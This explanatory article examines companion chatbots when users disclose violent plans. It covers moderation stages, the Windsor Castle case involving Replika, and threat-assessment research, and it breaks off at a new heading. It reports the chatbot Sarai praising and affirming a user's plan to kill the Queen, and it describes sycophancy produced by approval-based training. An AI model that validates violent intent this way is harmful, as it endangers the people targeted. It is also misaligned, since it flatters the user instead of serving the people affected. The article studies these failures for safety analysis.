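# Companion chatbots and users who disclose violent intentions

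## Companion chatbots and the route from a message to a human reader

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that a company designs, or a person uses, for an ongoing personal relationship. It usually has a fixed persona and remembers past conversations. A large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible replies) generates its answers, and the exchange can go on for years. Most conversations are ordinary, but some users write that they want to hurt or kill another person, and a few of them then try. One was the man who got into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 after telling a companion on the app Replika about his plan. A disclosure is a statement that reveals violent thoughts, intent or planning to the chatbot. What happens next depends on how the product works and whether anyone at the company reads the disclosure.

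Luka, Inc., of San Francisco, created Replika, among the oldest of these products, in 2017. It now offers text, voice and video calls with an animated friend whose personality the user can adjust. Character.AI lets adult users write their own characters or choose from many others. Nomi, from Glimpse.AI, lets users design one or more companions. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on the same kind of model, but their makers market them mainly for work, study and search. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, defines companions by this difference in marketing, since companies present them as sources of friendship, romance or emotional support, and as a remedy for loneliness.

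The chatbots' replies also differ, at least on average. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversation with Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model used as the general-purpose case. When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, and its estimated probability of offering practical help was 30 percentage points higher than Replika's. Replika more often asked follow-up questions and expressed warmth. Character.AI showed no dominant pattern, probably because its users had written so many different characters. The comparison is loose because the Replika and Character.AI users chose which chats to donate, while the GPT-4.1 users took part in a four-week experiment.

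### Persona, memory and approval

A persona is the character the model plays. Developers usually create it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on role and tone that the model receives along with the user's messages. On Nomi, users supply much of the persona themselves. According to eSafety's *Nomi.AI*, a guide to the app, they choose a name, a gender, a type of relationship and traits such as "flirty" or "shy", and can add a backstory. The app allows sexual and violent themes. With one setting switched on, a Nomi also sends unprompted messages about what it has supposedly been doing while the user was away. On an app like this, a sentence about killing someone may be part of a story, a fact about the user's life, or something in between.

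On its own, the model keeps nothing between conversations, so the app stores text about the user, called memory, and feeds it back to the model in later ones. Under Replika's *Privacy Policy*, the company keeps a companion's "memories" and diary for as long as the account exists, and the text of conversations for 24 months. A grudge that a user mentions in March can therefore shape a reply in June. The company also has both messages on file, even if nobody reads them.

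Developers also train models on human approval. People rate replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce the kinds they liked more often, a method commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Replika has gathered such ratings from its users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In an undated account of its safety methods, Replika conceded that users upvote replies that agree with them, and that the model "may start agreeing too much". This is called sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user whatever the merits.

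### How many people confide in chatbots

Estimates of how many Americans use chatbots for companionship or emotional support range from 4% to 27%, mostly because pollsters asked different questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots at all. In the same survey, 10% used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). The share getting emotional support was higher among adults under 30, at 1 in 5 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

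The high figure comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina, which classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". That group includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. Entertainment was by far the most common, at 66%. Only 20% of the group had turned to a chatbot when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of users whom chatbots had harmed, cites earlier surveys whose figures fall between those of the two polls. In these surveys, 16% of US adults had used AI for social companionship, and an estimated 8% of UK adults used it for emotional purposes every week.

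Companies' own user totals are less useful. Moore and colleagues cite a reported 40 million Replika users for 2025, and Replika now advertises more than 42 million. But *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about 542,000 monthly users. The larger totals presumably include everyone who ever signed up.

People also do only a small part of their confiding in dedicated companion apps. In the Elon survey, 83% of users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) gives figures of 44% and 3% for all US adults. Many people turn an assistant into a companion. Of the Elon group, 28% had given a chatbot instructions on how to treat them, and 19% had given one a name. If violent disclosures follow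 the general pattern of use, more of them go to ChatGPT than to Replika.

In the Elon survey, 39% had told a chatbot things they would not tell other people, and 31% had a lot of trust or complete trust that their conversations were private. One respondent described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". None of these figures measures how many users disclose a wish to harm someone else.

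### From the message to a reader

Suppose a user tells his companion chatbot that he is going to stab his former manager and that he knows when she leaves the office. The model replies, a classifier may flag the message, and a human reviewer may read it. The company may then act on the user's account and may notify someone outside the company.

The chatbot's reply arrives within seconds, and no employee sees it first. The model may ask what happened, urge the user to keep away from the manager, give a crisis number, refuse to go on, or play along in character. The developer influences the reply beforehand, through training and the system prompt. Replika's staff, for instance, wrote several hundred model answers on difficult subjects, including violence, and trained the system on them. The company said the result worked "reasonably well in short contexts". Juneja and Lomidze tested Replika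 with simulated users modelled on people at risk, and judged 15.2% of its 1,674 replies harmful. The share was 31.2% in a scenario about violent fantasies, but they capped each scenario at 15 turns, so that figure is based on a handful of replies.

A companion chatbot can normally only put text on the user's screen. Unless its developer has connected it to a phone line or mail system, it cannot contact anyone, even if it promises to get help. Replika tells users in immediate danger to exit the app and call the emergency services. That advice suits a person who is afraid of what he may do, but it is little help to the manager if the user doesn't want to be stopped.

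A classifier is an automated system that runs alongside the model and scores messages or conversations for signs of danger. If the score is high, the app may block the reply, show a list of helplines, or put the conversation in a queue for staff. The older Replika system sorted every message, from the user or from the model, into one of five classes (safe, unsafe, romantic, insult, self-harm) and answered self-harm messages with prewritten text. It had no separate class for threats against other people, so a threat against a former manager would presumably have counted as "unsafe", along with much else.

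Chai, another companion app, uses a classifier to identify a conversation's purpose and passes flagged messages about self-harm or child abuse to a separate model. It told eSafety that it avoids sentiment analysis, which scores text as positive or negative, because it does not suit fiction. This objection has some force, since angry and bloody language is normal in a horror story and someone planning real violence may write calmly.

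In **human review**, company staff or contractors read a flagged conversation. This is the first point at which anyone other than the user learns of the threat. If the classifier misses the message, very likely nobody reads it, because a conversation with a companion has no other member who might report it, as there might be on a social network. Replika's *Privacy Policy* provides for automated systems "and, where necessary, human review" to detect a risk of serious harm, for the stated purpose of showing the user safety resources. Moore and colleagues note that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in August 2025 that it would escalate conversations to human reviewers when a user indicates a risk of physical harm.

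**Action on the account.** The company can warn the user, suspend him or close the account. eSafety's evidence on how companion apps use these powers concerns sexual material involving children, and practice was uneven even for that material. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate it, a response the regulator called inappropriate. Closing an account ends any encouragement from the model, but the company can then no longer see what the user is planning. He may also have another chatbot to turn to, since 47% of the companion users in the Elon survey regularly used two or more.

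A company could notify someone outside it, such as a relative or an emergency service, but the disputed case is notifying the police. Referral means a company's own decision to pass a user's details or messages to police, rather than its response to a police request. The difference matters in the example because police who don't know about the man will not request his messages. Replika's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to share information in response to law enforcement requests but describes no routine for alerting the police on its own initiative.

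Small companion apps may lack several of these stages. eSafety required four companies to describe their safeguards between July and September 2025. It asked about child abuse material, self-harm and pornography but not threats to other people, so the answers on self-harm are the nearest available guide. Character.AI checked users' messages for self-harm on all its models. Nomi did not check them on half of its models, including the one it had developed itself, and Chub AI did not check them on any.

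Staffing differed as widely. Character.AI had 37 people working on safety, including 16 moderators, 11 of them on contract. In those three months, it confirmed 5,333 user reports of breaches across the three kinds of material that eSafety asked about. Chai reported the equivalent of 6.5 people working on safety. Nomi had seven employees and assigned none specifically to safety, though it said staff spent time on it. Chub AI had no safety staff. A company of seven can hardly keep a trained reader on duty through the night, even if it can write a good system prompt. Without that reader, a referral would have to be based on a classifier's score alone.

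Some of this has since changed or was due to change. Chai told the regulator it was rolling out a system to refuse and redirect certain harmful prompts, and Character.AI said it was working on a mechanism to detect negative emotion. Chub AI withdrew from Australia. As eSafety describes them, none of these changes addresses users who threaten someone else.

The evidence available and the stakes both increase as a message passes from the model to a human reviewer and then to the police. The model has the conversation and whatever the app has stored, and replying with a question does almost no harm to the user, even if he was joking. A reviewer can read weeks of earlier messages, which intrudes somewhat on the user's privacy, but still cannot tell whether he owns a knife or whether the manager he mentioned exists. The police could find out by visiting his home. It is hard to decide at which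 of these steps someone should act, and on what evidence.

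## The Windsor Castle case and what the court found

So far as the court heard, nobody outside the conversation took any of these steps in the Windsor Castle case. Jaswant Singh Chail, a 19-year-old former supermarket worker from near Southampton, spent about three weeks telling a Replika companion that he was an assassin. Police first came across him shortly after eight on Christmas morning 2021, in the private part of the castle grounds, wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow with the safety catch off. He told an officer that he was there to kill the Queen, and dropped the crossbow when the officer shouted at him to drop it.

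Chail pleaded guilty in February 2023, so no jury weighed the evidence. The fullest account is the judge's. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) sets out the chronology, the psychiatric evidence he heard over six days, and his findings. Chail admitted three offences: making threats to kill, in a video he sent to his contacts; carrying an offensive weapon; and an offence under the Treason Act 1842. Parliament passed that Act after two men had pointed pistols at Queen Victoria, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Windsor Castle intruder pleads guilty to threatening to kill Her late Majesty*.

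### A plan older than the app

Chail gave different dates for the idea. In a journal that he kept as a draft email, he traced it to his school days. He told the prosecution's psychiatrist that he formed the plan in early 2021, to give his life purpose and to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British troops fired on a crowd of Indians. He had visited the city with his family in 2018. The journal is poor evidence on dates, because he wrote in it that he would "remove the parts of me lying", and the court accepted that he might have rewritten entries to fit a story.

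His job applications are better evidence. Between February and April 2021 he applied to the Royal Marines, the Royal Navy, the Army and the Ministry of Defence Police, and at some point he began an application to the Grenadier Guards. None succeeded. He later accepted that he had made some of them to get close to the royal family, and Hilliard was sure this was true.

He also tried to get a gun on the dark web. In September he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas"; the Queen usually spent Christmas at Sandringham House. On 9 November he bought the crossbow and had it sent to a workplace instead of his home. In a laboratory test at 20 metres, a bolt fired from it went five and a half inches into simulated flesh.

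He joined Replika on 2 December, just over three weeks after buying the crossbow, and had chosen his target before he first messaged the chatbot. He made some of his preparations later. He bought an escape ladder and a spray for masking human scent in early December, recorded his video on the 21st and booked a train to Windsor on the 22nd.

### What Sarai replied

Chail named the companion Sarai and treated it as a girlfriend. He exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, an average of more than 200 a day. Hilliard summarised the exchanges he thought important. The prosecutor, Alison Morgan KC, read out others, which are public only through press reports such as The Journal's *Man who broke into Windsor Castle with crossbow to kill late Queen*.

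| December 2021 | What Chail wrote | What Sarai replied | Where the reply comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | He was an assassin; did Sarai still love him? | "Absolutely I do" | Press: The Journal |
| 11th | He was trying out something to hide his scent, and would probably die achieving his purpose | It wanted to prevent that; his purpose was to live | Hilliard |
| 13th | Was he mad, delusional or insecure? | It did not think so | Hilliard |
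| 17th | His purpose was to assassinate the Queen | "That's very wise" | Press: The Journal |
| 18th–19th | Did it love him only because of its programming? | It was "a robot through and through"; a day later, their love was real | Hilliard |
| 22nd | Could he go after his target earlier than planned? | That would be all right | Hilliard |
| 24th | He would die tomorrow | It would never let that happen, but they would be united in death | Hilliard |

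The press reports contain more replies like those of the 5th and the 17th. When Chail called himself an assassin, Sarai also replied, "I'm impressed". When he asked why his purpose was wise, it replied, with a smile written in as a stage direction, "I know that you are very well trained". That hardly answers the question, which suggests that the model was weak. *Your A.I. Companion Will Support You No Matter What* (Chayka, 2023), a *New Yorker* article, quotes a plainer exchange, in which Chail asked whether he would be able to do it and the chatbot replied, "Yes, you will." In The Journal's version, the reply was that he could succeed "even if she's at Windsor". Morgan told the court that Sarai appeared to "bolster" Chail's resolve.

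Fewer of Sarai's replies raised objections. The chatbot objected to Chail's own death on the 11th and again on the 24th, but the published extracts don't show it objecting to the killing of the Queen or asking him to think about her.

One journal entry raises the possibility that the chatbot also affected Chail's choice of place. He wrote that a confident voice had told him his target would be where he planned, although Sarai had said the target would be at a castle. The Queen was at Windsor that Christmas because of the pandemic. The judge drew no conclusion from the entry, and a chatbot could connect a queen with a castle without inside knowledge.

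Chail swore Sarai to secrecy before he named the Queen as his target. He wrote in the journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone else. He tried to email the journal to his twin sister at 1.52 on Christmas morning, but it did not reach her. The video went to her and about thirty other people at 8.06, about four minutes before the officer stopped him. For three weeks, the only warning anyone could have acted on was in the chat, and the sentencing remarks contain no sign that anyone at Luka, Replika's maker, read it before the arrest.

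### Where the psychiatrists differed

The argument in court was about Chail's state of mind, which would determine how far he was to blame and whether he went to hospital or prison. Two of the three psychiatrists, Dr Brown and Dr Jonathan Hafferty, had each been in charge of his care at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. The third, Professor Nigel Blackwood, had interviewed him for four hours and gave evidence for the prosecution.

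Brown and Hafferty diagnosed autism, though not a severe form, and a Broadmoor psychologist's assessment supported the diagnosis. Blackwood saw some of the traits, such as fixed interests and trouble forming relationships, but did not think they met the full criteria. All three found some depression, which Blackwood considered moderate at most and Hafferty considered moderate or worse.

They disagreed more sharply about psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. Chail said that since childhood he had seen and heard four figures, three men and a woman, whom he called angels. In hospital after his arrest, he said he believed the woman and the Replika companion were the same person. Brown and Hafferty saw this as part of a psychotic illness, as had the doctors who assessed him in the first days after the arrest. Brown and Hafferty could also cite his improvement on antipsychotic drugs as evidence.

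Blackwood thought that the figures were pseudo-hallucinations, experiences that a person knows to be unreal, and that Chail could call them up at will to feel less lonely. The three men had disappeared before Chail took any medication. Blackwood found very little sign of psychosis in the chat, where Chail had wondered whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming. According to the BBC's *Windsor crossbow intruder sent sex texts to chatbot*, Blackwood told the court in July 2023 that none of it suggested "a loss of contact with reality". The same report describes him as "neutral" on whether Chail had realised that Sarai was artificial. In Hilliard's summary, Blackwood takes the firmer view that Chail could still recognise that he was dealing with an AI.

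Brown and Blackwood disagreed about Chail's illness but nearly agreed about the chatbot. Blackwood thought its supportive programming "may have served to bolster and reinforce" Chail's intentions. Brown thought the chatbot appeared to have encouraged him, and that as a lonely, depressed and suicidal young man he would have been particularly vulnerable to this. Both described its influence as likely at most, and neither estimated how much difference it made.

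Hafferty treated the relationship mainly as a sign of illness. For months after his arrest, Chail had described Sarai as real, someone he could see and hear. Hafferty told the court that the relationship was "not rational", according to The Independent's *Teen who threatened to kill late Queen with crossbow*. He also doubted that Chail would have tried to kill the Queen, saying that Chail had expected the guards to shoot him first and was surprised to get as far as he did. Morgan replied that Chail had known throughout that Sarai was a chatbot and had been "testing" what the technology could do.

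### What the judge decided

Hilliard agreed with the Broadmoor doctors on most of the diagnosis. He accepted that Chail was autistic, giving more weight to clinicians who had treated him for months than to a single interview. He also accepted that Chail was psychotic by 25 December, and found that the psychosis could have begun no earlier than September. He called Chail's belief that he was talking to an angel through the chatbot delusional. Hilliard thought that by Christmas Chail also had the delusion that his purpose in life was to avenge injustice, and identified with "Darth Chailus", a villain he had invented and modelled on the Sith Lords of *Star Wars*.

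The judge's view of Chail's blame, however, was closer to the prosecution's. Chail had thought of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, when he was well enough to work and his family had no particular cause for concern. The idea "was not itself a product of mental illness". He became psychotic later, and the psychosis centred on what already preoccupied him, while he went on buying equipment and hiding its purpose. The judge therefore found that his responsibility was "still significant" and that a hospital order alone would not be enough.

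The judge sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, made up of 44 months for the treason offence, 16 for the weapon and 48 for the threats. He will then spend five years on extended licence, a period of supervised release. The judge combined the prison term with a hybrid order under the Mental Health Act 1983, which keeps Chail in Broadmoor until his treatment there is complete and then moves him to prison. His time in hospital counts towards the sentence.

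In setting these terms, Hilliard made allowances for Chail's age, remorse, clean record, mental disorder and guilty pleas, but not for anything the chatbot had written. He recorded Brown's and Blackwood's views on its encouragement, but made no finding of his own on whether it had encouraged Chail or whether that had mattered. In his conclusions, he discussed Sarai mostly as the object of a delusion.

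The surrender is the exception. Chail told the police in February 2022 that he had been hiding in "the perfect position" when he began to think about what he was doing. He said he then remembered that "earlier in the month she told me my purpose is to live", and walked out to the officer. Hilliard accepted this, writing that Chail remembered Sarai's words "and so he abandoned his plan".

That finding warrants some caution. Chail gave his account two months after the event, as a hospital patient, and he had an obvious interest in saying that he had stopped of his own accord. He never gave evidence in court, so nobody cross-examined him on that account. He had also told the officer twice, in the present tense, that he was there to kill the Queen. The judge mentioned the surrender while listing reasons to think that Chail had lost touch with reality, and did not discuss other explanations for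 it.

However, Sarai's reply of 11 December closely matches the words Chail recalled, and the officer saw him walking slowly through the grounds before anyone challenged him. The finding is probably right, and most retellings of the case leave out the reply it concerns.

### Whether "encouraged by a chatbot" is fair

The usual summary of the case is the headline of an Associated Press report, *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II* (Melley, 2023). The word "encouraged" goes back at least to the July hearing, when Guernsey Press' *Stars Wars fan who aimed to kill late Queen exchanged sex talk* (2023) reported that Sarai had "encouraged and bolstered" Chail. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Encouraged Attempted Assassination of Queen Elizabeth II* (2023), an AI-generated entry in an international register of AI incidents, goes further and describes the chatbot as "indirectly contributing"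 to the attack.

It is fair to say that some of the chatbot's messages encouraged Chail. A person who answered a declared assassin with "that's very wise" and "yes, you will" would have encouraged him, whatever they meant by it. But readers will naturally take "encouraged to kill" to mean that the chatbot gave Chail the idea or pressed it on him. The dates show that it didn't give him the idea, and no published message suggests that it pressed him. In every extract, Chail brings up the plan and the chatbot goes along with it. He told Brown that his angels, including Sarai, had never told him to assassinate the Queen and had "just encouraged him". It would be more accurate to say that a chatbot approved of a plan Chail had already made, and that he later credited another of its replies with making him give it up.

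It is much harder to say whether the approval changed anything. Chail was already committed enough to have bought a weapon, but people who have a weapon and a plan often don't carry the plan out, and three weeks of agreement could have kept him committed. The approval could also have affected the timing. On 22 December Sarai told him that he could act earlier than planned, and he booked his train that day. But the judge gave no time of day for either event, so the booking may have come first, and Chail had recorded his farewell video the day before.

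The best argument that the chatbot influenced Chail is that it may have made him more willing to die. He told Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was "quite a big motivating factor". He created the companion only in December, so this hope, in that form, cannot have been part of his original plan. The chatbot confirmed it on Christmas Eve. Someone who expects to meet his girlfriend after death has less reason to fear the guards. But the belief may have come from his illness, with the app giving it only a name and a face. The judge thought it a reasonable possibility that imaginary friends from Chail's childhood had returned in a new form.

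That overlap makes Chail's testimony weaker evidence, whether for or against the chatbot. When he said that Sarai had encouraged him, he may have meant the messages on his phone, the woman he had heard since childhood, or both, since he believed they were the same. His memory of being told to live is easier to trace to the chatbot because a dated message matches it.

Morgan described the "heart of the issue" as whether hallucinations had taken away Chail's self-control. The hearing did not set out to determine what the chatbot had caused, and Luka was not on trial. Morgan used the chat as evidence that Chail was rational and had an active sex drive, while the defence's expert used it as evidence that he was ill. The published extracts are a small selection from thousands of messages, chosen for those purposes, so their ratio of encouraging to discouraging replies may not match that of the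 full chat.

Because this is a single case with no comparison, nobody can know what Chail would have done that December if he had kept a paper diary instead, or if the chatbot had told him the planned killing was wrong. Experiments are needed to test whether such agreement generally strengthens a violent idea. The case does establish that a companion chatbot on the market in 2021 could respond with praise when a user said he intended to kill a named person. Chail's account of his surrender also suggests that a single reply could still affect what such a user did two weeks later.

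### What Replika's maker has said and changed

When the court sentenced Chail, Replika had not responded to the BBC's requests for comment. Replika said in its terms that it offered software to improve mood and wellbeing and was not a provider of medical or mental health care. A month later, discussing the product's risks in general, its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told Chayka that "people can make A.I. say anything, really," and that no company could make every conversation completely safe. By then, Victor, a fitness-themed character made by Meta, responded differently from Chail's chatbot. When Chayka tried to get it to support an attack on Windsor Castle, it answered, "That's not cool."

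Kuyda was more direct in a 2025 interview, though the account is an unofficial summary and puts the case in 2019 or 2020. According to TBPN Digest's *Eugenia Kuyda on Replika's 12-year journey, the loneliness epidemic* (2025), she said the company deliberately programmed early Replika models to shower users with affection to make up for the models' limitations. She described the model Chail used as highly agreeable and not very smart, and said it went along with him. She concluded that agreeing with everything a user says is not a safe design. This comes close to admitting that the replies of December 2021 resulted from a choice the company made.

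No change to the app has a documented link to the case. The most relevant known change is the extra training on model answers, which taught the system, in Replika's words, to "not condone violent actions". The company's undated account says this training took place in the previous year. Because the account also mentions ChatGPT, which was released at the end of November 2022, the training probably took place in 2022 or later, after Chail's arrest.

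The same account describes an "I'm in crisis" button for users who may physically harm themselves "or anybody else". Pressing it shows a notice that Replika was not designed for a health crisis and the number of a suicide hotline. A user in Chail's position would have had to press the button himself, and would then have been given a hotline that is not meant for people planning to attack someone else.

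In February 2023, the month Chail pleaded guilty, Replika stopped its companions from doing erotic roleplay. Kuyda told Chayka that the aim was safety. The host of a late 2024 podcast interview, Pioneers of AI's *Replika is building your next friend*, traced the change to users' complaints about unwanted sexual messages. Neither Kuyda nor the host connected it with the Windsor case. Many users were furious about the change, which Kuyda described as "maybe a little bit too safe", and the company later reversed it.

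In the podcast she also said that Replika triages "suicidal, self harm, and homicidal behavior" and hands those users to "the right experts". The only experts she named were suicide hotlines, and she did not mention the police. She said that after the dispute over roleplay, the company added a way for users who dislike an update to go back to the model they had when they signed up, because that is the one they grew attached to. She did not say whether later safety training carries over to the older models.

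## Violent thoughts, threats and plans told apart

When Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin, he already owned a crossbow. Someone starting a spy story on the same app could have typed the same sentence. Threat assessment is the practice of telling these two people apart. It grew out of US Secret Service work after attacks on public figures. Its practitioners look at what a particular person says and does instead of asking what type of person becomes violent. They use several everyday words in a narrow sense.

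| Term | Meaning | What a user might write about a former manager |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Hostility, with no idea of doing harm | "I can't stand her" |
| Fantasy | Imagining serious harm, with or without a wish to do it | "I picture pushing her down the stairs" |
| Threat | Telling the target that harm is coming | "You'll pay for this", sent to her |
| Intent | A decision to do harm | "I'm going to stab her" |
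| Plan | Working out how, where and when | "She leaves at six by the back door" |
| Preparation | Getting the means | "The knife came today" |

Researchers call violent fantasies violent ideation. *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues, 2025) includes thoughts of killing, seriously hurting or humiliating another person. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, a study of a questionnaire on such thoughts, separates them from threats and plans. Clinicians often use the term "homicidal ideation" more loosely. In *Refractory Homicidal Ideation in a Young Adult Male*, a psychiatric case report, it covers anything from a vague idea to a detailed plan, so the phrase in a medical record doesn't show whether the patient has a plan.

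*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), an FBI report on 63 people who opened fire in public places, defines a threat as telling the target that you intend to harm them. By this definition, a man who tells only his companion chatbot that he will stab his former manager has disclosed an intent but has not threatened her, because she has heard nothing. If he tells a friend, that is leakage, which means revealing to a third party that an attack may be coming.

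### Making a threat and posing one

A person makes a threat by saying they will harm someone, and poses a threat by moving towards doing it. Many people do one without the other. Frederick Calhoun, who studied two centuries of threats against US federal judges, called those who make threats howlers and those who pose them hunters. Of the shooters the FBI studied, 40 had a target in mind, and 22 of those had threatened or confronted the target beforehand, nearly always in person. The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023), which covers 180 attackers from 2016 to 2020, found that 41 had threatened the people they later attacked.

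Silver and colleagues cite six earlier works, including Calhoun's, to support the claim that direct threats do not correlate with later attacks. They suggest one reason is that a written threat prompts police involvement and tighter security, which someone planning an attack does not want. But much of the work they cite concerns judges, members of Congress and film stars, who get letters from strangers. It is less useful for assessing a man who threatens his ex-wife, since he probably knows where she lives.

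Threat assessors describe someone who poses a threat as moving along a pathway. It starts with a grievance, which is a sense of having suffered a real or imagined wrong, and the idea of settling it by violence. Planning and preparation follow, then an approach to the target and the attack. Silver and colleagues could identify a main grievance for 50 of the 63 shooters, usually something personal such as a rejection or the loss of a job. Chail's grievance, a massacre in 1919, was unusual, but the rest of his year fits the pathway well.

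Researchers developed the pathway to violence by working backwards from attacks, so it can't show how many people start along it and then stop. Moving along it can also take a long time. For 59% of the attackers the Secret Service studied, the first warning sign came more than a year before the attack.

### How common violent thoughts are

Most people who imagine killing someone never go beyond imagining it. Kenrick and Sheets (1993), in *Homicidal Fantasies*, asked people with no known history of violence whether they had ever had such a fantasy. In their first study 73% of men and 66% of women said yes, and in their second 79% and 58%. A later study by the psychologist David Buss, which the University of Texas at Austin (2005) publicised, found higher rates, 91% of men and 84% of women. Many of the fantasies were intense and detailed and resembled those that actual murderers reported, so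 vivid detail is poor evidence that someone intends to act on a fantasy.

Estimates of how common violent thoughts are depend heavily on the question asked. About 36% of young people in a Swiss study had ever thought of taking violent revenge. An analysis of US emergency departments put homicidal ideation at only 0.25%, presumably because few patients mention such thoughts and doctors record the ones that worry them. Eisner and colleagues, who followed 1,555 people in Zurich from childhood, found that violent thoughts became less frequent between the late teens and 24. They wrote that such thoughts are typically a response to a threat or a humiliation.

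*Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation* describes a survey of 5,726 school students in China, in which 9.9% reported thoughts of murder, 2.8% plans, 1.3% preparations and 0.6% an attempt. Roughly one student reported an attempt for every sixteen who reported thoughts of murder. The data are self-reported, and some teenagers may have used "attempt" loosely.

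Violent thoughts may be more significant in people who have already committed crimes. Iowa State University reported that offenders with homicidal ideation were more likely to commit a variety of serious crimes. The criminologist Matt DeLisi, one of the researchers, said the thoughts become a problem when a person starts considering when killing would be appropriate.

### How often attackers tell someone

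About half to two thirds of mass attackers gave some warning in words, depending on what the researchers counted. The strictest of the three large American studies is *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021).

| Study | Attackers and evidence | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | 170 people who carried out public shootings with at least four victims killed, 1966–2019; public records | Telling a third party of an intent to do harm | 46.5% |
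| Silver and colleagues | 63 active shooters, 2000–2013; almost entirely police files | Any clue to a third party, including hints and writings | 56% |
| U.S. Secret Service | 180 attackers in public places, 2016–2020; open sources | Any threatening or otherwise concerning communication | 66% |

Young attackers leak their intent more often. Seven of the eight shooters under 18 in the FBI sample did, as did 12 of the 13 who attacked schools below college level in Peterson's study. What people say is often vague. Of the 79 shooters in that study who leaked their intent, 35 spoke of a shooting and the rest spoke of violence in general. Most leaked it in person. They told co-workers or bosses (15) and wives or girlfriends (14) far more often than mental health professionals (3) or police (2).

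The counts could be wrong in either direction. Peterson and colleagues relied on what became public, so they will have missed some remarks. They may also have counted some odd comments as warnings only because the speaker later killed people. The larger problem is that all three studies started from attackers. They show how many attackers leaked their intentions, but a company reading a user's messages needs to know how many people who say such things go on to attack.

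### The signs assessors weigh

A named target makes a disclosure more alarming and identifies someone who may need protection. But the lack of one is little reassurance, because in 68% of the attacks the Secret Service studied, the attacker did not single out particular individuals. In the FBI's study, Silver and colleagues found at least one targeted victim in 64% of cases. The figures differ partly because the FBI study counted members of an identifiable group as targets.

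Weapons are just as ambiguous a warning sign. Of the shooters the FBI studied, 25 legally bought a gun for the attack, but 22 already had one and didn't need to buy another. A purchase matters most when it is out of character.

Of the 41 attackers who threatened their eventual target, only 16 said where they would attack and only 14 said when. The Secret Service concluded that waiting for a threat with both details means missing chances to prevent violence. This is a problem for any company that calls the police only when danger is imminent.

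Planning usually leaves more time. Among the shooters whose planning time Silver and colleagues could establish, 77% had planned for a week or more. But planning happens largely in the attacker's head, and only nine of the 63 shooters scouted the target, probably because most attacked places they already knew. If a user thinks aloud to a chatbot, the conversation may therefore reveal planning that friends and police usually miss.

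Assessors also listen for last-resort language, in which a person says that violence is the only choice left and time has run out. A person's actions can suggest the same thing. The Secret Service found that 51 of the 180 attackers it studied had left final messages or carried out final acts, such as recording a farewell video, ending a lease or no longer buying pet food.

The TRAP-18, a checklist for assessing possible terrorists, covers eight warning behaviours that appear close to an attack and ten longer-standing characteristics (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020, *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*). According to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a case study of the 2018 shooting in Pittsburgh, the four behaviours that best separate attackers from non-attackers are last-resort behaviour, movement along the pathway to violence, identification with earlier attackers or a warrior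 role, and a burst of activity; leakage, another of the warning behaviours, is not one of the four.

No single sign is enough to identify an attacker, because many harmless people show the same sign and many attackers never do. Silver and colleagues say that no checklist or algorithm identifies a future shooter. People around the shooters in their FBI study had noticed an average of 4.7 worrying behaviours per shooter, which is why assessors look for several signs together and for changes in behaviour. But the study had no comparison group of equally troubled people who hurt nobody, so this average can't serve as a threshold.

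### When the person also wants to die

Almost half of the shooters in the FBI's sample (30 of 63) had thought about or attempted suicide at some point, most of them within the year before the attack. The files were inconclusive for another 28. By comparison, about 4% of American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2015. In Peterson's sample, 53 shooters had been suicidal beforehand and another 68 intended to die in the attack, together more than two thirds of the total.

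Despair can turn outwards when a person blames somebody else for it. Wanting to die also removes much of what deters people from killing, such as the fear of prison or of an armed guard. Some attackers plan to die, by suicide or by provoking police to shoot them. Chail expected to die and looked forward to joining Sarai.

Peterson and colleagues think that leakage is often a cry for help. In their model, shooters who had been suicidal beforehand had 3.7 times the odds of leaking, and those with a history of counselling had seven times the odds. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the first could be anywhere from 1.0 to 13.6. People in counselling also leave more records, so investigators may simply have found more of what they said. If leakage is a cry for help, punishing the person who leaks may make the crisis worse.

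Very few suicidal people are a danger to anyone else. But an app that screens only for self-harm may flag some future attackers as suicidal and miss their talk of harming other people.

### How well professionals predict violence

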